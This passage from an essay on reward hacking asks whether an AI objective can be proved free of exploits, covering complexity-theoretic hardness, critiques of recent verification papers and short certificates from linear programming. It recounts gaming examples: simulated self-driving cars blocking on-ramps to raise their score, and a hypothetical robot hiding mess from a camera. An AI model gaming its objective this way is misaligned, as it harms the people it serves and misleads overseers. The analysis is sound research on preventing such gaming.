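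For finite sets, the paper finds no matching guarantee that a useful, imperfect but safe world model exists. Its counterexample is a task with three strategies that every possible world model ranks in the same order. No such model exists for this task, but this does no harm because there is nothing to exploit. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee one.

It then relaxes the definition. A reversal now counts only if the simulator and reality disagree by more than some tolerance ε on both sides: one strategy is better by more than ε in reality, and the other is better by more than ε in the simulator. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes at any step. There are no reversals larger than ε as long as the system's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that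 matter to its plans, is at most

*H* = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The paper calls this the safe horizon. With a δ of 1% and a tolerance of one full step's reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. The bound is tight because the paper constructs a pair of models that fails at any longer horizon.

Within the safe horizon, the simulated value of any strategy is off by at most ε. A reversal larger than ε on both sides would require the errors on its two strategies to total more than 2ε, which is impossible. This proof covers every strategy without examining any of them, but it requires knowing δ, which is itself a limit on the simulator's error in every situation.

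### Is the definition too strict?

Many reversals are harmless. With the repaired camera, a robot that cleans on 99% of days and idles on the rest scores 7.92 and is worth 7.92. One that cleans on 97% of days and hides the mess on the other 3% scores 7.94 but is worth only 7.61. The second robot scores higher and is worth less, which is enough to make the objective hackable, even though the loss is too small to justify recalling the robot.

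Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it counts strategies that score badly but do a great deal of good. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would produce a reversal, but nobody needs to worry that a dishwashing robot will find that strategy. Skalse and colleagues do worry about simple strategies with low scores and high real value. A system might find one early in training, which would lead people to trust the objective, and then lose real value as its score rose further. They suggest counting only reversals that lose more than a set amount of real value, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

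Optimizing a hackable objective often causes no collapse in true reward. Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, each with a random true reward, and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward. Most such proxies rank some strategies wrongly, so they are hackable in the strict sense. As optimization increased, true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments. This shows that a hackable objective isn't always hacked, but the environments had at most a few hundred situations, so the figure can't be carried over to a modern AI system.

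Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the strict definition and judge an objective against a base policy, an ordinary way of acting such as typical human driving. The score must correlate with the real value in situations that arise under the base policy. The objective is hackable if the strategy with the highest score has less real value than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles, which usually goes with short journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. The true reward, which penalizes travel time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

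In the office example, this definition sensibly rejects the faulty camera and accepts the repaired one. Suppose the base policy cleans on 90% of days, idles on 9% and hides the mess on 1%. Because hiding is so rare, even the faulty camera's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the real value. But the strategy that scores highest on the faulty camera is to hide the mess every day, which is worth −5, while the base policy is worth 7.15.

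This requirement considers only the highest-scoring strategy, and training may stop just short of it. If the penalty for the bulge were 2.01, cleaning every day would still be the best strategy, with a score of 8, but hiding every day would score 7.99. The objective would meet the requirement, although a robot could get nearly the top score by hiding rotting mess under the rug. The threshold of exactly 8 has the same problem, so a sensible requirement has to allow for imperfect training.

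### A claim that can be true

What designers can hope to certify is a weaker universal claim, with a stated set of strategies Π, a score threshold *s* and a floor *v* for the real value:

∀π in Π, if *S*(π) ≥ *s*, then *V*(π) ≥ *v*

This claim can hold despite reversals, as long as no high-scoring strategy falls below the floor. A useful objective can satisfy it, but deciding whether one does can take an enormous amount of work, because the claim covers every strategy in the set.

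The claim's usefulness depends on the numbers. For each score threshold, the table shows the lowest real value among all the robot's strategies that score at least that high.

| Score of at least | Lowest real value, faulty camera | Lowest real value, repaired camera |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −5 | 8 |
| 7.9 | −5 | 7.35 |
| 7.5 | −5 | 4.75 |
| 7 | −5 | 1.5 |
| 6.5 | −5 | −1.75 |
| 6 | −5 | −5 |

With the repaired camera, any robot that averages at least 7 does at least some good, so training can fall a full point short of the best score. Some strategies that score below about 6.8 are harmful, but the office can see the score, so it can switch off any robot that averages less than 7. With the faulty camera, no threshold helps, because a robot that hides the mess every day can meet any of them.

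The choice of Π matters just as much. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired objective has no reversals on a set of two strategies, the best one for that objective and a reference strategy. The claim is universal over that set, but it does not cover a system that settles on a third strategy.

Larger sets require a measure of how far the score can stray from the intended goal. The simplest is the largest error in the reward for any single step. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that when a system changes its strategy, the gain in real value is at least the gain in score minus 2*H* times that error, where *H* here is the number of steps. If each day's score is off by at most 0.1, a gain in score of more than 6 points over 30 days must be a real improvement. The bound is useless for the repaired camera. The camera overrates hiding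 by 11 points a day, so the bound subtracts 22 points a day from a gain in score that can never exceed 8.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new strategy improves real value over the base policy. The bound holds even if the score has large errors in rare situations. It depends on how well the score correlates with real value under the base policy, and on how far the new strategy drifts from the situations and actions that the base policy usually produces. A system can therefore maximize its score minus a penalty for drifting. In the traffic simulation, the best version of this penalty raised the true reward to −1,150, about half as far below zero as the base policy's. If the bound is above zero, the new strategy is better than the base policy, but the bound doesn't guarantee that an improvement is possible.

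Another measure is the angle between the two rewards, which is zero exactly when they rank all strategies alike. Karwowski and colleagues use an upper limit on this angle to calculate when to stop training so that real value never falls. In their experiments, this prevented every collapse but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

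*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances for comparing rewards, and the angle is one of them. Up to constant factors, these distances match the most real value that anyone could lose by switching to a strategy with an equal or higher score, so that worst loss is small exactly when the distance is small. The claim with thresholds can hold even when the distance is large. For example, the repair to the office camera narrows the angle only from about 93 degrees to about 69, because hiding still scores far above idling, but every robot that scores 8 is now harmless.

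Calculating any of these distances requires knowing the intended goal, or at least having reliable judgments of it, and estimates from samples can be far off. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the STARC method estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that rank all strategies identically, where the true distance is 0, and 1.71 between a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates put the test rewards in the right order, which is enough to choose between candidate objectives but not to certify one.

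## How hard is it to prove that no strategy is an exploit?

A useful objective can satisfy a claim with thresholds, such as "every strategy that scores at least 8 does some good". In the worst case, proving that an objective satisfies such a claim is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and in some environments it is much harder.

### Turning a formula into an objective

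Let a strategy be a string of *n* bits, one for each yes-or-no choice a robot makes. A circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and it is small if the number of gates is polynomial in *n*. Two circuits take the strategy as input. The score circuit outputs 1 if the strategy scores well, and the harm circuit outputs 1 if it does harm. An exploit is a strategy for which both circuits output 1.

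The question "Is there an exploit?" is in NP because both circuits are quick to run. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because we can turn any formula with *n* variables into an objective for a robot with *n* choices. The robot scores 1 if its choices, read as values of the variables, make the formula true, and 0 if they don't. Every strategy in this construction does harm, so the exploits are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula.

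The three-part formula from the earlier satisfiability example becomes an objective for a robot with two choices, *x* and *y*. Its only exploit is to answer yes to both. Adding the fourth part, which made the formula unsatisfiable, removes that exploit. Any proof that the new objective is safe also proves that the four-part formula is unsatisfiable.

Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. This one takes little longer than copying out the formula, so a fast method for detecting exploits would also solve satisfiability quickly. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, so the same method would solve them all quickly. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. Certifying that an objective has no exploit is coNP-complete, because the objective is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

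These objectives may seem absurd, because when the formula is unsatisfiable, the objective is safe only because no strategy scores anything. Giving the robot one more choice, *z*, fixes this. If *z* is yes, the robot cleans the office, scores 1 and does good. If *z* is no, everything works as before. There is now always a good strategy with a top score, and there is still an exploit exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

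The scoring can also be simple. Satisfiability remains NP-complete when each part of the formula has only three variables, so the designers could award one point for each part that is true and treat full marks as a good score. Each point then depends on three of the robot's choices, or four with *z*. Someone could understand every line of such a scoring sheet and still be unable to tell whether some harmful strategy gets full marks.

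### What rests on unproved conjectures

"Hard" has two meanings here, and each depends on a different conjecture. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can correctly sort all objectives of this kind into safe and unsafe. If NP ≠ coNP, every method of proof leaves some safe objectives without a short certificate. The second would be worse for an inspector, because even a writer with unlimited time could not produce short certificates for those objectives.

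A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also prove that P ≠ NP. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a polynomial-time algorithm gives an equally fast algorithm for the opposite question, so if P = NP, then NP = coNP. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP. If P ≠ NP but NP = coNP, every safe objective of this kind would have a short certificate, but finding it could be infeasible.

Both questions were still open in early December 2026. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Anthropic's paper, as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, leaves P versus NP unresolved. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson felt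 for the first time after that week's results that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Such a proof would rule out a fast general algorithm for certifying objectives, but it would not rule out short certificates.

If P = NP, certifying would take only polynomial time, which theorists count as easy, but it might still be impractical. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that a proof of P = NP need not supply a method fast enough to use. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but with 300 choices it would not finish in any practical amount of time.

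### Robots that look before they act

The robot in the reduction makes all its choices in advance, in a world without chance. Real systems react to what they observe, and their actions don't always work. Planning researchers have long studied how hard it is to tell whether any strategy can beat a threshold score under these conditions. Their results apply to exploits in the same way as before. If every strategy in an environment does harm, then every strategy that beats the threshold is an exploit, so certifying the objective means proving that no strategy beats the threshold.

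The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, called states, the actions available, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, classified how hard it is to find the best strategy when the description lists every state. If the system always sees which state it is in, the problem is in P. If it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, because a strategy is then just a list of actions. If it sees part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

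The proof is harder when a system can observe a little than when it can observe nothing, because each action can then depend on everything the system has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different histories after 50 steps, and a strategy has to specify an action for each. An exploit may therefore be too long to write down. It may also be too complicated to carry out. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that, most likely, no system could follow the best strategy efficiently, even after unlimited preparation.

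Listing every state is also infeasible for most environments. An office described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ states, although the facts and the rules by which they change may fit on a few pages. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) illustrates such compact descriptions with a sand castle. The two facts are whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging once and then building once therefore succeeds with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8. Building twice without a moat succeeds slightly more often, with probability 7/16.

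Even this two-step plan can unfold in several ways, and the number of ways can double with every step. Littman and colleagues show that evaluating a fixed list of actions in a compactly described environment is complete for PP, the class of problems that ask whether a majority of exponentially many cases pass a quick check. So even a short exploit can be hard to evaluate exactly. In practice, this matters mainly when the result is close to the threshold, because averaging a few thousand simulations of the plan is enough to confirm an exploit that exceeds it by a wide margin.

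The table gives the exact class for each setting. The last column is the one that matters to an inspector.

| Setting | "Some strategy beats the threshold" | "No strategy beats it" |
|---|---|---|
| All states listed, system sees the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| All states listed, system sees nothing, limited steps | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| All states listed, system sees part of the state, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
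| Compact description, short list of actions | NPᴾᴾ-complete | coNPᴾᴾ-complete |
| Compact description, system sees the state, polynomially many steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact description, system sees the state, no such limit | EXP-complete | EXP-complete |
| System has only probabilistic information about the state, no limit on steps | Undecidable | Undecidable |

NPᴾᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve by guessing a short answer and checking it with a PP computation. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) found still harder variants, some of which require exponential space.

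The two columns agree in the rows for PSPACE and EXP. These classes, like P, don't change when "yes" and "no" answers are swapped, so refuting an objective becomes as hard as certifying it. An exploit may exist without any witness short enough to present.

This matters less than it seems, because a strategy too large to write down is also too large for a real system to run. Littman and colleagues restrict themselves to plans of polynomial size for the same reason. With that restriction, the problem returns to NPᴾᴾ and the asymmetry reappears. If the strategy's value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, must also have a short description, the class drops to Σ₂P, according to *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011).

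The EXP result doesn't depend on any conjecture. Theorists have proved that P ≠ EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can certify every objective in a compactly described environment. If only strategies that a system could actually run count, ruling out such an algorithm requires assuming that P ≠ NPᴾᴾ, which nobody has proved.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proves that in partly observed environments, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a strategy within a fixed fraction of the best, unless P = NP or, for strategies that use the whole history, P = PSPACE. When the environment is described compactly, even coming within a fixed number of points of the best score is EXP-hard. Some of the proofs also rule out fast estimates of the best score, which is the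 number an inspector would want.

The problem in the last row is worse than exponential. Madani, Hanks and Condon's *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can decide for every environment whether an exploit exists if the system runs for an unlimited time and has only probabilistic information about its state. The asymmetry between finding an exploit and proving that there is none is strongest here. A computer that tries finite plans in order of length, calculating each one's chance of success, will eventually find one that beats the threshold if one exists, but will otherwise search forever. No sound proof method can cover every case without an exploit, because running it alongside the search would then decide every case.

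### Learned graders and arbitrary programs

Many objectives today are reward models, neural networks trained on human judgments to assign a score. Their designers can't read the scoring rule from the network, but the score is still the result of a calculation, so one can ask whether any harmful input gets a high score.

Certifying a neural network reward model is hard largely because the network's units can act as logic gates. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, then ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "and". Similarly, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*) computes "or", and 1 − *x* computes "not". A network of ReLUs can therefore compute any logical formula with roughly one unit per gate, and the reduction from satisfiability applies unchanged. This makes certifying such reward models coNP-hard, even if everyone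 agrees about which strategies do harm.

Real networks also take fractional inputs. Katz and colleagues covered this case in their 2017 paper introducing the verification tool Reluplex. According to Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, they proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In that problem, the answer is "yes" if some input meets a set of conditions, such as being harmful and receiving a high score. Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete.

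If the grader can be any program, no algorithm can certify every safe objective. For any program *M*, we can write a grader that gives 0 to every strategy except one harmful one. For that one, it runs *M* and gives full marks once *M* halts. The objective has an exploit exactly if *M* halts, so an algorithm that could recognize every safe objective would solve the halting problem. This is an instance of Rice's theorem.

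Graders in use have time limits, though. If a grader must return its score within a polynomial number of steps, a polynomial-size circuit can compute the same score, and certifying the grader is back in coNP, provided that harm can also be recognized in polynomial time. Undecidability is therefore a reason to require time limits, but it has little bearing on graders that already have them.

### The alignment trap

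Two recent papers draw much broader conclusions from results like these. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that society will demand near-perfect safety from more capable systems, while checking for it becomes intractable. Yao judges a single system by its error rate, the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely, and asks whether that rate is at most some tolerance ε. Inputs to the system correspond to strategies for an objective.

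Yao's main proof is a reduction from formulas with *m* variables. It constructs a system that acts unsafely on exactly those inputs that make the formula false. The system's error rate is therefore 0 if the formula is true for every input, and at least 2⁻ᵐ otherwise. An inspector who could tell whether the rate was at most some ε smaller than 2⁻ᵐ could also tell whether a formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. The argument is correct, but it covers only values of ε below 2⁻ᵐ.

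Yao's proof requires the tolerance ε to be smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number of input bits. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹, of the kind demanded in aviation, meets that condition only for *m* up to 29. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. For systems with more input bits, 10⁻⁹ is too large for the proof to apply. The proof therefore doesn't support Yao's claim that this tolerance falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

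A different argument shows that it is still hard to decide *exactly* whether a complex system's error rate exceeds a fixed tolerance. One can build a system that errs at exactly the permitted rate, with a formula determining whether it also fails on one more input. But nobody needs to settle a difference that fine. If about three billion random tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 10⁻⁹, however large *m* is, as long as the tests resemble the inputs the system will receive.

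Yao replies that capable systems are optimizers and seek out the rare cases that random tests miss. This is a good reply for objectives, because even a single exploit among 2³⁰⁰ strategies may be found by training. The appropriate tolerance is therefore zero, at which the reduction works for every *m*.

Yao's other theorems hold up less well. One states that robustly safe settings of a neural network have measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being robustly safe. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change can make a safe network unsafe. But it also assumes that the safety margin changes continuously, which implies that a network with some margin to spare stays safe under every small enough change. The safe settings around that network then form a region of positive measure. Yao's own experiment also suggests that the safe set has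 positive measure. Of 50,000 random policies of a simpler, linear kind, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability of at most 1%, but the expected number would be zero if the safe set had measure zero.

Under another theorem, which assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe, the fraction of perfectly safe policies is at most 2 to the power −2ᵐ. The office robot has many harmless ways to spend a day, and its designers don't choose among them by picking a function at random.

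Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques there is a policy that none of them can fix. A technique that replaces every system with one that does nothing is a counterexample if doing nothing is safe, as it is in Yao's own construction. This technique is useless, but the theorem doesn't require techniques to be useful. A further theorem does exclude techniques that destroy a system's capabilities. Its proof relies on a secret cryptographic trigger that an inspector supposedly can't detect, but the trigger sets off a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only about one time in a thousand.

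The coNP-completeness result still holds despite all this, and it is the important one for anyone who judges objectives. It doesn't imply that safe systems are vanishingly rare or that no technique can align a system, and the paper gives no valid proof of either claim.

### The verification trilemma

In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a procedure for certifying AI systems can be any two of sound, general and tractable, but not all three. A sound procedure never passes a misaligned system, a general one passes every aligned system and covers all possible inputs, and a tractable one finishes in polynomial time.

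If P ≠ NP, this conclusion follows from the hardness of checking neural networks alone. A sound and general procedure would have to give the right answer for every network, and that problem is coNP-complete even for simple properties. (Agarwal calls it NP-complete, but the property must hold for every input, which makes the problem coNP-complete.) For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, Agarwal also invokes Rice's theorem. That argument works only if a transformer can simulate any program, which requires unlimited precision or an unlimited amount of text to work in, so it doesn't apply to a deployed model with fixed precision and a cap on its output.

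Agarwal adds two more proofs and presents the three as independent barriers. Their conclusions can't be independent, because "a sound and general procedure is never tractable" and "a sound and tractable procedure is never general" both mean that no procedure is sound, general and tractable. Only the reasons for that conclusion could be independent, and the two that Agarwal adds are weak.

One argument, by Agarwal, starts from the fact that swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes its internal workings but none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that two systems with identical outputs on every input can still differ in whether they are aligned, and concludes that a sound procedure can't judge both correctly. But the main theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on a system's outputs. These two assumptions contradict each other, so the theorem in its full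 form doesn't apply to any case.

The evidence for the assumption doesn't support it either. Agarwal cites game-playing agents that trained on levels where a coin always lay at the end, and learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. The example shows how little a limited set of tests can establish, but the agents' outputs do differ from those of well-aligned agents once someone moves the coin. The proof also never uses the time limit, so if it worked, it would rule out even slow procedures that are sound and general, which Agarwal elsewhere says exist.

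The remaining proof assumes that a fast procedure can judge a system only by its outputs on a limited number of inputs. Two systems could then give the same outputs on all of those inputs and differ on others. This does limit testing, but the inspector in Agarwal's own definition receives the system itself, including its parameters. Someone who can read the objective can do more than try inputs, as the algebra for the repaired camera showed.

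Agarwal sensibly advises stating openly which property one has given up. One of the suggested options is to make the problem tractable by limiting the inputs to a bounded range, but a bound alone doesn't make the problem easy, because the reduction from formulas uses only inputs of 0 and 1. A more promising option is to give up on passing every aligned system, like an inspector who rejects anything that lacks a clear argument for its safety.

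### Whose worst case?

A hardness theorem shows that no fast algorithm handles every problem in a family, but it doesn't show that any particular problem in the family is hard. In a trivial sense, a single objective is never hard, since a program that just prints "safe" gives the right answer for any safe objective. Lusena and colleagues show that fast planning algorithms can't come with a guarantee, but add that in many environments such algorithms will be both fast and close to the best.

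Young overlooks this in a paper about an AI system that follows written principles such as "be helpful", "be honest" and "protect privacy". Each principle can have two meanings, and rules specify which meanings fit together. Young proves by a reduction from 3-SAT that deciding whether a consistent reading exists is NP-complete. The paper then suggests that a system that answers complex questions of this kind quickly can't have checked its reading completely. But a quick answer is suspicious only if there is some reason to think the particular case is hard. A computer can instantly check all eight readings of three principles, and even with three hundred principles, the rules might have a structure that makes the answer obvious.

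Even if P ≠ NP, typical instances of a hard problem might be easy. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes meta-complexity as the study of how hard it is to determine how hard problems are, including how often hard problems are hard. Cryptographers need typical instances to be hard, because a code that is usually easy to break is not secure. Designers of objectives would benefit from easy instances, some of which have short proofs that no strategy is an exploit.

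Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that an optimizing system turns every deployment into a worst case. This argument conflates the choice of strategy with the choice of objective. The system chooses the strategy, so an inspector does have to consider the worst one. But worst-case complexity concerns the worst *objective*, and the designers, who choose the objective, don't have to pick one that encodes a difficult formula.

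Companies may have reasons to choose an objective that is hard to check. They train reward models because nobody could write down a simple rule for what makes an answer good, and nothing in that training favours networks that are easy to certify. The hardness results mean that anyone who promises a quick certificate for a reward model has to identify something about that model, or about the strategies open to the system, that makes it easier to certify than the general case. They don't prove that any particular reward model is intractable.

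## When does a short proof of safety exist?

A short proof of safety exists when passing a few checks guarantees passing all the others. With the repaired office camera, for example, three short calculations prove that any robot scoring at least 7 is worth at least 1.5 a day, whatever its mix of cleaning, hiding and idling.

### Three checks for infinitely many strategies

The sums test whether each behaviour obeys one inequality:

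value ≥ 6.5 × score − 44

| Behaviour | Score | 6.5 × score − 44 | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hide the mess | 6 | −5 | −5 |
| Idle | 0 | −44 | 0 |

All three behaviours pass, and so does any mix of them, because a strategy's score and value are averages over the same days. A robot with an average score of at least 7 therefore has an average value of at least 6.5 × 7 − 44 = 1.5. Nobody can prove a higher minimum, because a robot that cleans on half the days and hides the mess on the other half has an average score of exactly 7 and an average value of exactly 1.5.

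The numbers 6.5 and 44 come from plotting every strategy with its score on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis. The strategies fill a triangle whose corners are the three behaviours. The whole triangle lies on or above the line through the corners for hiding and cleaning. Between those corners the score rises by 2 and the value by 13, so the line's slope is 6.5.

Finding the worst robot that scores at least 7 is a linear program, because it means minimizing one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. Every linear program has a dual, which here is the problem of finding the line that proves the highest floor. By the duality theorem, both problems have the same optimal value as long as some strategy reaches the required score.

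Farkas's lemma is the yes-or-no version. Either a list of linear inequalities has a solution, or we can multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. An exploit is a solution to such a list, whose inequalities require a high score, a negative value, and shares of days that add up to 1. So if no exploit exists, a short sum proves it, and that sum is about as easy to check as an exploit would be.

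The certificate assumes a value for a hidden mess. If the mess did 9 points of harm a day instead of 5, the robot that cleans half the time and hides half the time would still score 7 but would be worth −0.5. The designers need a lower bound on the value of each behaviour and a complete list of behaviours, but they don't need exact values. For example, a robot that scores at least 7 does no net harm as long as a hidden mess does at most 8 points of harm a day.

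### One number for each situation

The office robot starts every day afresh, but for most systems the effects of earlier actions persist. Suppose the camera doesn't detect a hidden mess on the first day, before anything rots, but the rug bulges from the next morning on. The robot can then dig the mess out or leave it there. The inequality to prove is now value ≥ 9 × score − 64.

Hiding breaks this requirement, because it scores 10 and so would have to be worth 26, but it is worth 0. Hiding counts against the robot later, though, so we can add a credit of 26 when the rug goes from flat to bulging and subtract it when the rug goes flat again.

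| Rug | Action | Score | Real value | Credit | Value plus credit | 9 × score − 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Clean | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Flat | Hide the mess | 10 | 0 | +26 | 26 | 26 |
| Bulging | Dig it out | 4 | −2 | −26 | −28 | −28 |
| Bulging | Leave it | 3 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −37 |

Every row passes once we count the credit. Credits and charges alternate, so if the rug starts flat, they never add up to more than 26, however long the robot works. Over 300 days that is less than 0.1 a day, so a robot that averages 7.5 must be worth at least 3.4 a day. The robot has two choices each day, so it could spend the 300 days in 2³⁰⁰ ways, and the four rows cover them all. They also cover robots that toss coins or react to what they see.

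The same method works for any environment small enough to list state by state, provided the system can see which state it is in or does no better when it can't. The certificate is a single slope and one number for each state. The inspector checks one row for each action in each state, using the average credit where the next state depends on chance. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, that is 10,000 rows, while there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies even if we count only those that always take the same action in the same state. Linear programming finds the numbers in polynomial time, so planning in this setting is in P.

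An office with 300 rooms, each with its own rug, has too many states to list. If the rooms don't affect each other and their totals add up, the inspector can still use a credit of 26 per bulging rug and check the same four rows for each room. But if points depend on combinations of rooms, as they do in objectives built from logical formulas, this shortcut no longer works, and in the worst case the problem is coNP-complete again.

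### A bound on every poker opponent

Some environments are just about small enough. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, computed a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They proved that if the players take turns dealing, no opponent can win more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game from it on average. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.)

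Here the computed strategy corresponds to the objective, and an exploit is an opponent that beats it. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. A toy version with six cards and only 288 decision points has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies.

The proof computes the best reply instead of listing every opponent. With one player's strategy fixed, the other player faces an ordinary planning problem. We start from the last bet and work out which choice earns the opponent more on average for each hand they might hold. Then we do the same for the bet before it, and so on back to the start of the game. The result is the most that any opponent can win, and the work is proportional to the size of the game instead of the number of strategies. Bowling and colleagues write that people long thought this calculation intractable for a game of this size, until a faster method used regularities in the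 cards and payoffs.

Finding the strategy took more work than checking it. A linear program can find one for smaller games if it describes a strategy by the probabilities of a player's own sequences of moves, which keeps the program's size polynomial in the size of the game. For the full game, the group had two copies of an algorithm play each other through the whole game tree 1,579 times, each shifting towards actions that would have done better. This took 68.5 days on 200 computers. Nobody has to trust that algorithm, because the best-reply calculation checks the strategy it produces.

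Playing against the strategy would be a poor substitute for the proof. Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After roughly 61 million games, the strategy would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead.

A proof about poker needs no separate assumption about the intended goal, because the chips are both the score and the goal. The rules also list every legal move. The bound doesn't apply to an opponent who can see the cards reflected in a window, because the model doesn't include that possibility.

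### A colouring and 200 terabytes

Complete rules don't guarantee a convenient proof. Suppose we want to colour each whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (*a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5) is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for those up to 7,825.

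Suppose we colour each whole number from 1 to n red or blue, trying to avoid any three numbers of the same colour with a² + b² = c². We can think of a colouring as a strategy with one yes-or-no choice per number, and of a colouring that avoids all such triples as an exploit. Exploits exist when n is 7,824, and a computer can check one in a second. It fits on a page as a grid of coloured squares. If we add one more number, there are more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, and the proof that none of them works takes up almost 200 terabytes.

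To produce the proof, Heule and colleagues translated the problem into a satisfiability formula with two parts for each triple, one that forbids all red and one that forbids all blue. One program split the search into a million cases by fixing the colours of well-chosen numbers, and then split each case further. A second program derived a contradiction in every case. The computation took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processors. They had expected it to take 300,000 hours with the program's standard rule for choosing which numbers to split on, so even a huge proof of this kind depends on finding some structure.

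Compression only reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided up the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a more detailed version of the proof, which filled 389 terabytes and took 2,608 processor days to run through a formally verified checker.

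There is a much shorter argument that no successful colouring can include 7,825. In every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so it can't have either colour. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the two sums. But the claim about every successful colouring is also universal, and proving it takes a large computation of its own.

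This is one problem of one size, so we can't infer from it how proof length grows in general. Heule and colleagues suggest that a short proof might exist that nobody has found, but also that their enormous division into cases might be the best there is.

The claim is pure arithmetic, and "harm" here means only a successful colouring. The inspector has to trust the program that translates the triples into a formula, but that program is only 19 lines long. No such program exists for translating "the office is better off" into a formula.

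### What 124,416 contexts make exact

When there are few enough cases, a computer can check every one. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* to study graders that are wrong in known ways. Their systems explain the decisions of a gate, a list of rules that determines whether an AI agent may use a tool. The gate's decision depends on ten features of a request, such as the tool, the target and the user's level of authorization. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, called contexts.

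In a task from Arunkumar and colleagues, a language model has to name the features behind a gate's decision. A set of features is sufficient if no change to the other features would alter the decision. This is a universal claim, and a program can settle it by looking up the decision for every combination of the other features. The researchers use this method to compute the gate's decision in every context, all the smallest sufficient sets, and the correct reward for any explanation the model submits. They could also calculate exactly how a grader's decisions would change if its copy of the rules were outdated. For example, deleting one particular rule changes the decision in 10.11% of all contexts.

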